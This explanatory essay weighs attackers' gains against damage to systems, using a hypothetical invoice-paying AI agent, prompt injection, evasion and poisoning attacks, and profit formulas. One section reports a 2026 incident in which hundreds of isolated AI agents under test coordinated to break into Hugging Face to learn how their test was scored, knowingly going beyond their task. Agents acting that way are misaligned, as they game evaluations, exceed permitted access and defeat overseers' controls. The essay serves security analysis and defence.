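# What an Adversarial Attack Is Worth: Attackers' Gains, Damage to Systems, and Defence by Fixing and Detecting

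## Why a successful attack is not always an effective one

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system behave in a way its operator does not want. In machine learning, the study of such attacks began with spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how researchers showed in 2004 that changing a few words could get a spam email past a learned filter while leaving it perfectly readable. The targets now include AI agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as sending an email or making a payment, and receives the result. Judging how serious an attack is requires knowing both what the attacker gains and what everyone else loses, and these amounts can be very different.

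Suppose a company lets an agent read incoming invoices and pay them. Someone hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent follows it as though the accounts department had written it. A tester who checks only whether the agent obeyed would record a success, whatever happened next. A thief would call the attack effective only if the money reaches an account the thief controls and stays there long enough to withdraw, so a payment that the bank blocks is worth nothing. A saboteur, such as a former employee with a grudge, cares instead whether suppliers go unpaid, or whether the records become so muddled that the company has to switch the agent off for a week. The engineer responsible for the agent would call an attack effective if it harms the company, its suppliers or its customers in any way, and would also worry about a harmless attempt, because the next one may do harm.

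### Kinds of attack and the threat model

The trick with the invoice is a prompt injection, in which an AI agent reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if its user had given them. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive data and instructions through the same channel, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. It normally comes from the user, whereas a prompt injection usually comes from a third party and the user is often the victim.

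Older kinds of attack remain in use. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it, for example by mistaking a doctored stop sign for a speed limit sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes examples in the training data, sometimes so that the trained model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. In a resource exhaustion attack, a category that includes what the NIST taxonomy calls energy-latency attacks, the attacker gives a system work that uses up time or computing power until the service slows for everyone else.

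An agent can also do harm with no adversary involved. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that guidance issued by three US agencies in October 2026 separates this case from an attack. The agencies call it a "control incident" when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. Actions caused by a prompt injection don't count, because an adversary instructed them. The same event can still be both a control incident for the agent's operator and an attack on another company, if the agent breaks into that company's system without being instructed to.

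A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, which Biggio and Roli call goal, knowledge and capability. For the invoice agent, the attacker might want money, know that the company uses an agent but not which model, and be able to send attachments but not change the training data. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box in between. They often test the white-box case even where it is unlikely, because it shows how badly the system could perform at worst. The attacker's goal and capability matter as much as their knowledge, since an insider who can edit the list of approved suppliers, for example, does not need a prompt injection.

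### What an attack breaks, and what it is for

Most threat models define the attacker's goal as violating some property of the system. Vassilev and colleagues use the usual three goals. An integrity violation makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce output that suits the attacker. An availability breakdown keeps other people from using the system when they need it. A privacy compromise, known in traditional computer security as a breach of confidentiality, leaks restricted information. For generative models they add misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on use. Most jailbreaks belong in this category.

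*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) applies the three properties to a program that classifies Flash files as harmless or malicious. A malicious file that gets through violates integrity. If the program flags harmless files, legitimate users lose access to them, which violates availability. If the program leaks confidential information about its users, it violates privacy.

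These categories are useful to an engineer because each identifies something to protect, but they reveal almost nothing about an attacker's motive. A thief who diverts a payment and a saboteur who scrambles the ledger both violate integrity. An extortionist could get a company to pay either by freezing its agent (availability) or by threatening to publish the agent's mailbox (confidentiality). The NIST taxonomy lists targeted misinformation under integrity, along with recommendations for fraudulent products and links to fake login pages. The misinformation could serve a propagandist, while the other two look like ordinary theft. Misuse enablement comes closer to describing a purpose, but the taxonomy deliberately does not specify what people who get past a refusal want the material for.

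An older classification starts from purpose. In 2004 Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues, in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, needed a realistic opponent for a network of library computers that preserves academic journals. They borrowed a distinction from military intelligence between capabilities, what an adversary could do, and intentions, what the adversary is likely to try. They sorted intentions into five classes:

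| Class | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Stealth | To damage the system by altering its state, unnoticed until the damage is complete |
| Nuisance | To discredit the system by setting off its intrusion alarms again and again |
| Attrition | To stop the system for long enough to hurt the organisation that depends on it |
| Thief | To take services or valuable information, for as long as possible |
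| Spy | To observe who uses the system and what they do |

The thief in this scheme needs the victim's system to keep running, whereas an attrition attacker wants it to crash. Rosenthal and colleagues cite the Sobig viruses, whose creators apparently used infected machines to send spam, which a crashed machine could not do. But the same tool can serve both purposes, and investigators suspected that the infected machines also took part in attrition attacks on anti-spam services. Some of the five classes can be a means to a further aim. For example, an attacker may cause a nuisance only so that administrators learn to ignore the alarms before the real attack.

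A more recent scheme, from Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, distinguishes value-extractive, evasive and suppressive adversaries. It is less help with the thief and the saboteur than one might hope, because the value-extractive class covers both acquiring an asset and destroying it. The suppressive class is the interesting one. Such an adversary's payoff is

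*u* = *U*(ideal) − *U*(actual),

the shortfall between what other people could have achieved together and what they did achieve. The adversary need not take anything. Hirota also shows that waiting can pay: if the stakes are growing, an adversary may prefer to bear the cost of keeping a system fragile now and bring it down later. Hirota offers this as an idealised model and not as a description of any real group. Still, it suggests a reason for caution about an intruder who has done no harm so far, especially if the company keeps giving its agent more to do.

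The most general way to write down a purpose is as a function that the attacker maximises. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) credits the suggestion to Laskov and Kloft, and *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) adds the assumption that the adversary acts rationally, within the limits of knowledge and capability. In the notation of Maiorca and colleagues, the best attack is

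*A*\* = arg max *W*(*A*′; *θ*), over all *A*′ in Ω(*A*).

Here *A* is the attacker's original material, Ω(*A*) is the set of altered versions the attacker can make, *θ* is what the attacker knows, and *W* measures how well an altered version meets the attacker's goal. The formula does not restrict *W*, which could count dollars stolen, hours of downtime or newspaper headlines.

In practice, researchers tend to replace the attacker's real goal with one that is easier to compute. When Maiorca and colleagues attack their own detector, the goal is to make a malicious file look as harmless as possible to the classifier while adding at most *k* features. This goal leaves out what the attacker would gain once the malware is inside a victim's computer. The constraints still reflect the real purpose in one way, because they allow the attacker only to add content to the file. Removing something could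 break the malware, and malware that gets past the detector but fails to run is useless. Researchers take a similar shortcut with jailbreaks. Vassilev and colleagues note that some automated methods search for inputs that make the model begin its answer with "Sure". A model can begin that way and still go on to write nonsense.

### Success, gain and damage

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a test's definition of success. The attacker's gain is what the attacker keeps after the costs of finding the attack, running it and collecting the proceeds. System damage is the loss the attack causes to the system's owner, its users and third parties, regardless of who benefits.

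Invented figures for the invoice agent show how much they can differ. A thief sends 200 doctored invoices and the agent obeys 40 of them, a success rate of 20%. The bank blocks 38 of the 40 payments, and the other two bring in $6,000. The thief spent $1,000 on preparation and pays $3,000 to the people who withdraw the cash, so the gain is $2,000. The company loses the $6,000 and spends another $50,000 on an investigation and on processing invoices by hand while the agent is off, so the damage is $56,000, not counting anything its suppliers lose. If the bank had blocked all 40 payments, the success rate would still be 20%, the thief would have lost $1,000, and the company would still have spent most of the $50,000. The former employee would have been satisfied with either outcome, despite the money spent on the attack, because a saboteur's gain is the disruption itself.

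A contest is zero-sum when one side gains exactly what the other loses. Attack and defence are generally not zero-sum, because the attacker's gain does not always equal the damage to the defender. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, criticise earlier work for assuming that attacker and defender have exactly opposite objectives. In their model, the attacker receives a reward *R*(*v*) for an attack *v* and loses *c* if the defender catches it. The attacker keeps the reward even if caught, much as the maker of a malicious phone app keeps what the app earned before the store removed it.

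Their model supports only part of this point. They set the defender's loss from an attack equal to the attacker's payoff and then add a loss for false alarms, so the game departs from zero-sum only because of false alarms. They also prove that it is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. A model has to give each side its own payoffs to represent a thief who nets $2,000 and causes $56,000 of damage. Security games, a family of models in which a defender protects a set of targets, allow this, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes them as "not-necessarily-zero-sum". *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) likewise argues that flexible payoffs better capture how an adversary and a classifier interact. These are arguments about how to build a model, and the difference between the attacker's gain and the defender's loss in real attacks still has to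 be measured.

The sensible defence depends on whether the attacker wants to steal money or do damage. Holding every payment to a new account for a day takes away most of the thief's gain but barely hinders the saboteur, who may even welcome the delay. Good backups of the ledger limit the damage a saboteur can do but do little to stop a thief.

A worst-case assumption, such as treating an attack as zero-sum, is useful for setting an upper bound on damage, but it is a poor guide to which attacks will come or what to work on next. An engineer who does not know who will attack can plan for someone who wants to do as much damage as possible, and a defence that limits the damage from that person also limits it from anyone else with the same abilities. However, Dritsoula and colleagues call this assumption too pessimistic and say that it leads to worse defences in practice. Assuming the worst about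 an attacker's capabilities causes a related difficulty. Rosenthal and colleagues granted their adversary a million hijacked computers for 100 hours, concluded that nobody could afford even to test a defence on that scale, and settled for making the system fail slowly enough for people to step in.

### The engineer's two responses

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. The engineer can respond to an attack in two ways. The first is bug fixing, which means removing or narrowing the vulnerability by changing code, retraining a model or withdrawing a permission. For the invoice agent, withdrawing a permission may be the most dependable fix. Vassilev and colleagues report that current measures against prompt injection do not stop every technique, and suggest designing applications on the assumption that injections will sometimes work. If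 the agent can pay only approved accounts, it is of little use to the thief even when it follows the thief's instructions.

Attack detection means recognising an attack during or after it, so that someone can stop or reverse it. Its value depends heavily on timing. An alert before a fraudulent payment settles saves the money, while one a week later mostly helps with the next attack. Its value also depends on the false alarm rate, the share of legitimate activity that a detector wrongly flags, because staff who spend their days checking genuine invoices will eventually stop looking closely.

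Bug finding means looking for vulnerabilities, before or after release. It is separate from detecting attacks, although the NIST taxonomy also refers to the need to "detect vulnerabilities" in models. Bug finding includes red teaming, in which experts attack a system on its developer's behalf, and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Vassilev and colleagues place both under evaluation, and put the monitoring of users' activity under deployment. Bug finding can succeed when there is no attacker, and a detector can catch an attack even if nobody understands the underlying flaw. Neither fixes the flaw, so a company that knows about one and leaves it alone is as exposed as before.

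AI agents pose a particular problem for detection. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which summarises the findings of a May 2026 NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, reports that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss a prompt injection. The invoice agent, for example, logs in with its own credentials and makes a payment of a kind it makes every day. The only unusual thing about the transaction is a sentence in an attachment.

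## Identifying the attackers a system really faces

To write a threat model for the invoice agent, the engineer has to decide who might attack it. Almost anyone could have a reason to, and defending against all of them would cost more than the agent saves. The engineer can shorten the list by asking four questions: who can reach the system, what it controls that they want, whether they have an easier way to get it, and what happens to them if they get caught.

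### Four questions about each attacker

Anyone who knows the right email address can send the agent an invoice, but only a few employees can edit the list of approved suppliers, and only the developer's staff can change the model's training data. Researchers often ignore what an attacker can access. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) examines a published attack in which a doctor or nurse opens a patient's records without good reason and makes other requests to hide this from a model that monitors the hospital's access logs. The attacker would need full knowledge of that model, which the IT staff presumably look after. Even if partial knowledge of the logs were enough, the attacker would have to know roughly 24,700 requests a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Someone in the IT department might know enough, but could also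 bypass the detector.

Who wants to attack a system depends on what it controls. The invoice agent makes payments and can read suppliers' prices, so thieves and competitors belong on the list of likely attackers, and foreign governments probably do not. A power station attracts different attackers. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were behind about 75% of them.

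Asking whether the attacker has an easier route rules out many attacks that look alarming in a laboratory. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the example of altering a medical scan so that a model misdiagnoses cancer. An attacker with that much access could change the patient's record instead, with far less effort. Similarly, someone who wants to take money from the company's account may not need to trick the invoice agent if an email in a supplier's name can persuade a clerk to change the supplier's bank details.

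Penalties vary as much as costs do. An employee who tampers with the supplier list risks prosecution and the loss of a job. A thief in another country may lose only an email account, and can open a new one and try again. Penalties also deter companies. Raff and colleagues point out that a firm copying a rival's translation model would face legal risk and have to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times to cover every pair of languages. Given the risk and the work, the firm might as well build its own model.

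### Three cases from industry

Research on attacks against machine learning often assumes a technically sophisticated attacker. A typical attack uses the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to an input affect the output, to find the change that best fools the model. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use simpler methods. The team, which includes staff of Meta and the Norton Research Group, draws its evidence from three cases of attackers trying to evade a detector.

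Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, and a spammer has to get past them all. The automation layer blocks bots and scripts, which also stops anyone from probing the system with a rapid series of queries. The access layer looks for fake and stolen accounts. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting much faster than an ordinary user. The application layer comes last and examines the content, using the kind of deep learning classifier that research papers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer was responsible, and Facebook may respond by banning the account, removing the post, showing a puzzle to screen out bots or waiting. The same post can therefore get different results on different days. The case is good evidence that outsiders can learn little about the system, but weaker evidence of how well it works, because Apruzzese and colleagues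 give no figures for how many attacks each layer stops.

For the second case, the researchers looked for sophisticated attacks among phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. A commercial detector made up of several image classifiers had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. Among pages imitating the 40 most popular targets, it marked 9,174 as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion, which they studied closely. The attackers had used simple tricks, sometimes several on one page. They had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the company's name out on 16. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades.

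However, the sample contains only pages that the detector scored as uncertain. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" score and never reached an analyst, so the most sophisticated attacks could be missing. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot prove how an attacker made any particular page. Their finding that simple tricks are common and sometimes work is better supported than any estimate of how rare sophisticated ones are.

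The third case is a 2021 contest in which entrants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, so that seven detectors would each put the probability of phishing below 0.1. Four teams managed all 70 evasions within the 42 days allowed, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, and the team with the fewest queries won. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the effort an attack takes, but it is misleading here. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, finished on the last day. The winners therefore took up to 84 person-days, compared with 12 for the third-placed entrant, although they spent some of that time waiting to see how others did. The fourth team automated its queries, which probably took little human effort. A criminal who pays nothing for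 queries might well prefer that approach, unless the target blocks repeated attempts, as Facebook does.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that economics is the main driver of security for both attackers and defenders. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale mark in common, not computing an adversarial example. They recommend weighing the attacker's benefit against the attacker's cost to judge how likely an attack is, combining that likelihood with the damage, and only then deciding whether a countermeasure is worth its cost. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% did not mention cost, and those that measured it often left out human time and expertise.

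### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, put the question of reach to 271 people who work with AI in industry. Their survey ran from April to July 2023 and asked what an outsider could see or change in one of the respondent's systems. The most common answer, at 32.8%, was that outsiders could submit queries and see the results. In another 25.1% of cases they had no access to anything. The survey found some systems open to each of the six types of attack it covered, but the shares differ widely:

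| Attack | What the outsider needs | Share of systems that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | The model itself, and the ability to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without access to the model | The ability to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Copying a model | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Planting a backdoor in the training data and using it | Training data, and the ability to submit inputs | 4.7% |

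Research attacks often assume conditions that don't match practice. Of 11 papers on evasion without access to the model, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. Most systems that accepted queries allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. However, an attack that needs 500 queries also works against every system that allows more, and about a quarter of respondents allowed at least 1,000, which makes the mismatch less important. The gap is clearer for poisoning. Of 16 papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, while under 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. However, 48.1% adapted models from third parties, which an attacker could have tampered with earlier.

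These are practitioners' own accounts, and an attacker may have ways in that the practitioners do not know about. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and they call the results a "momentary picture". The survey is therefore a poor guide to systems like the invoice agent, whose purpose is to read what strangers send it.

### Does the model itself have to be robust?

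A robust model is one that an adversary cannot easily fool. Making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Raff and colleagues report that training it can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing power. In the 2025 version of their paper, they argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for robust models, because attacks are unlikely or other measures work better.

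Their 2023 version supports this with a break-even calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models are equally good when

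*z* = *Ap*.

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Including the cost of training raises this threshold, and if *z* is greater than *Ap*, the robust model isn't worth having however much each mistake costs.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, as Raff and colleagues recognise. A bank can often recover a loan that it approved by mistake, but not one that a fraudster has moved abroad. If a mistake on an attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary one, their equation gives

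*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

With *k* = 10 and the other figures unchanged, a robust model would break even at about 86% accuracy instead of 94%. The first calculation is therefore little reassurance to a company that knows it loses a lot to fraud.

Raff and colleagues also argue that changes outside the model can make attacks rarer or harmless. A company can require a credit card or a registered key before anyone submits a query, sign its training data cryptographically so that tampering can be detected, and have people check a random sample of the model's decisions. In one of their eight case studies, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. Registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have helped more than a better face model. By contrast, they think robust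 methods were among the few workable defences for the antivirus product Cylance. Anyone could buy a copy and study it at home, and researchers found that adding certain text to malicious files made its model classify them as harmless.

### Past rarity and the attacks of 2026

The case against robust models is weakest in its estimate of *p*. Raff and colleagues set it near zero for several kinds of attack, relying on their own judgement and on the scarcity of real examples. That scarcity predicts few future attacks only if attackers' costs and abilities stay the same. Incident records are also an unreliable count of past attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such records may miss attacks, because if researchers cannot tell how someone made a phishing page, the company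 it fooled probably cannot either.

Both groups accept part of this objection. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out that powerful adversaries will someday target the models inside real systems. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option. They say robustness should already be a concern for governments, banks and other lucrative targets, and for companies that supply models to others.

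Attackers' costs fell in 2026. In April, the UK ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned in their *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats* (2026) that serious attacks had long relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were becoming able to do the same work. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that by November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining AI agents built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The security firm Infrawatch tracked 10,848 services running such tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

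The methods were still simple. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools targeted leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports a similar pattern in the NCSC's annual review for the year to August 2026, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or weaknesses in public-facing applications or remote services. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues, since attackers used better tools to do the easy things faster, and it supports Raff and colleagues' advice to put ordinary controls first.

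The evidence does not support treating *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks, as fixed. Attacks in the evasion contest were limited by skilled human time, and AI agents reduce how much of it an attack needs. An attack that took an expert 12 days in 2021 may have been rare mainly because few criminals had such an expert available. If attacks rise from 1% to 5% of inputs in the equal-cost calculation, the robust model breaks even at 90.25% accuracy, which is much easier to reach than the accuracy it needs at 1%. The NCSC's findings do not show that criminals have begun to use sophisticated attacks on models themselves, so they are a reason to revise the estimate of *p* regularly, but not to make every model robust. For the invoice agent, the more urgent change is that someone who would once have sent three doctored invoices can now send thousands of different ones.

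In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. This forecast is reasonable for human attackers, but the attackers in one major incident in July 2026 were not human.

### An attack to find out how a test was scored

OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve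 as intended, and they hoped to learn how to get a passing score anyway.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, based this on the agents' messages and on about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning. Because there was so much material, METR's investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from the data. The motive still appears well supported, because the agents under investigation discussed it at length.

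Hugging Face could not easily have predicted this attacker by asking who would profit from a break-in or who had a grudge. The agents were not trying to make money or cause damage, and the information they sought had little value to anyone outside the test. Penalties might not have deterred them either. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, partly to help the other agents. A list of possible attackers should therefore include other organisations' AI agents, and the question about what the system controls should cover anything that might help an agent complete a task.

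### A sample list of attackers

The table below applies the four questions to the invoice agent. The entries are illustrative, and a real company would fill them in from its own records and permissions. The attacker's easiest route often avoids the model entirely. The last column describes what the attacker would count as success, which the company may not notice.

| Attacker | Objective | Cheapest route | Sign of success |
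|---|---|---|---|
| Thief outside the company | Money | An email in a supplier's name asking a clerk to change bank details | The thief withdraws the money before the bank can recover it |
| Dishonest employee | Money, without losing the job | Adding an account to the approved supplier list | Small payments continue for months and nobody asks about them |
| Former employee with a grudge | Damage | A login that the company forgot to cancel | The company switches the agent off or misses its payments |
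| Competitor | Information about prices | Asking a supplier, or hiring someone who knows | The competitor undercuts the company's next bid |
| Independent hacker seeking a reputation | Attention | A harmless prompt injection in an invoice | Other people repeat the demonstration or write about it |
| Another organisation's AI agent | Information that helps with its task | Any poorly protected system that holds the information | The agent completes the task or gets a better score |

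## Estimating what an attack pays

A thief will attack the invoice agent only if the attack seems likely to pay, and the engineer can roughly estimate whether it would. The estimate is of little use for the former employee with a grudge, who may be willing to lose money on an attack.

### A formula for profit

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a deliberately simple model of what an exploit is worth to someone who wants money:

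value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit.

The profit per exploit is what the attacker makes from each victim, and the number of victims is how many people or devices the exploit reaches. The attacker pays the upfront cost before earning anything, and it is much the same whether the exploit reaches ten victims or ten million. This cost also includes buying leaked passwords or renting malware.

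The formula has no separate term for failed attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker spends an average of *c*/*p* per success. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) gives an early example. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to exploit flaws that were already public. A run cost $3.52 on average and 40% of runs succeeded, so each working exploit cost an average of $8.80. The comparable figure for a human expert was $25, a rough guess that assumes half an hour's work at $50 an hour.

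Carlini and colleagues argue that failures matter little, because an attacker whose exploits fail 10% of the time loses only 10% of the value. This overstates the attacker's profit, because failures reduce revenue but not costs. If an attack brings in $100 and costs $80, losing a tenth of the revenue cuts the profit from $20 to $10.

Cashing in and punishment are also easy to overlook. Carlini and colleagues treat the cost of turning access into money as part of the profit per exploit, and they leave out punishment altogether. With all these terms written separately, the formula becomes

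expected gain = *N*(*pkG* − *c*) − *D* − *F*.

The attacker tries *N* targets at a cost of *c* each. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a successful one takes a sum *G*, of which the attacker keeps a share *k* after cashing in. *D* is the upfront cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. *F* is the expected cost of punishment, which is the chance of getting caught times what the attacker would pay to avoid the penalty.

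For the thief who sent 200 doctored invoices, *p* is 1%, *k* is one half, *G* is $3,000, *D* is $1,000 and *c* is close to zero. The gain is therefore 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $3,000 − $1,000, or $2,000. A 1% chance of a prison sentence that the thief would pay $200,000 to avoid would cancel this gain, but *F* is close to zero for a thief the police are unlikely to catch.

### How a tiny success rate can pay

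Spammers seem to make money even though they fail almost every time. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how much they make by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers) that sent spam. The researchers ran eight of the machines that relayed orders to the infected computers, and changed the links in some of the spam to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites.

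Over 26 days, one campaign sent almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy through these machines. About a quarter reached a mail server. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, or one purchase for every 12 million emails sent. The purchases would have totalled $2,731.88.

Pharmacies of this kind typically paid a commission of 40–50%. A 50% commission would have earned the spammer less than $1,400, or about $4 per million emails. Hiring someone to send the spam would have cost a little under $80 per million emails, or more than $25,000 for the campaign. Storm kept sending it anyway, and Kanich and colleagues infer that the botnet's operators were probably advertising for their own profit. As evidence, they note that the pharmacy emails and the emails that spread Storm's malware went to almost the same mix of addresses. If they are right, the main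 cost was the labour of perhaps two or three good programmers.

The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, which puts its total pharmacy sales at around $7,000 a day, and at $3.5 million a year if the campaign never stopped. That is a lot of money, but far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that a security expert at IBM had spoken of. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their success rate to other campaigns, and 28 purchases is a small sample. The comparison of costs is more reliable. The campaign lost money at the market price of sending spam and could make money only for someone who sent it much more cheaply.

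### Why many feasible attacks never happen

Most people with poor security come to no harm in a given year, which is surprising if so little success can be enough. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), explain that a large-scale attack has to pay on average over everyone the attacker tries, not just in the cases where it works. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

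Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, separates attacks whose cost barely rises with the number of victims, such as spam, from those that take effort for each victim. Spam-like attacks reach many people but are easy to notice, so they attract defenders and competing criminals. Attackers who spend effort on each victim have to choose victims carefully, which is hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs at least one success in every 20 attempts to avoid a loss. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among other people. For comparison, Herley cites mammogram figures in which a positive result is only about 14 times more common among women with cancer than among women without it.

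Many people who would be profitable to attack are safe because attackers can't pick them out. Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that a targeted attacker needs wealth to be visible and concentrated in a few victims. Companies are easier to pick out than individuals because many publish their accounts and name their suppliers.

### From access to money

Attackers who break into a bank account still have to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud, so thieves often depend on money mules, many of them unwitting, who receive the stolen money and pass it on by an irreversible method. According to Herley, a thief can use each mule only once or twice before the transactions start to bounce. A thief with 1,000 stolen bank passwords and ten mules could therefore use about 20 of the passwords, and the other 980 would be worth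 very little. Herley also cites anecdotal reports that stolen logins sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

In the formula, *k* therefore falls as the number of successful attacks rises, unless the thief can recruit more mules, so estimates that multiply the number of stolen passwords by the average bank balance can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Some attackers avoid this difficulty, for example by using ransomware, which turns damage into income by getting the victim to pay. Others have nothing to cash in, such as hackers who want recognition and may need only a screenshot.

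An attacker who controls a bank account may still be unable to empty it, as an experiment by Carlini and colleagues illustrates. They simulated an attacker who could run code inside a customer's online banking page, and had a language model try to send $500 to an account of the attacker's choice. The model navigated the menus and forms for about $3, but the real bank asks the customer for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient, which would have stopped the transfer.

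### What cheap language models change

Until recently, criminals who wanted to make money at scale mostly attacked popular software and did the same thing to every victim. Carlini and colleagues explain both habits with their formula. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so the smaller program is rarely worth attacking. Studying each victim also costs too much. A typical attacker therefore encrypts everyone's files and demands a ransom, even though some victims have backups and others have files they would pay far more to keep private.

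Language models reduce both the upfront cost and the cost per victim. Suppose a prompt injection works on one brand of invoice agent. It costs $20,000 to develop and $5 per company to adapt and send, and it succeeds against one company in 200. Each success steals $3,000, of which the thief keeps half. The thief then earns an average of $7.50 per company targeted and spends $5, so he needs to target 8,000 companies to recover the $20,000. If AI reduces the upfront cost to $2,000 and the cost per company to $1, he needs only about 310. A brand that previously had too few customers to interest a criminal would now be a reasonable target, even though its security has not changed.

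Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could find valuable information cheaply enough for an attacker to profit, using half a million emails of 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional tool for finding sensitive data searched all the emails for $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, though just under 70% of the items it flagged as passwords were real. A language model found over 600 with more than 95% accuracy, but cost roughly $60 to $100. The extra cost is worth paying if a password is worth more than $0.40 to the attacker, or a credit card number more than $4.48, assuming that sorting out the false positives costs nothing.

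These break-even prices apply to an attacker who already has the emails and is choosing between two ways of searching them. They leave out the cost of breaking in and of turning what the search finds into money. Carlini and colleagues caution that people share passwords by email much less often now than they did at Enron.

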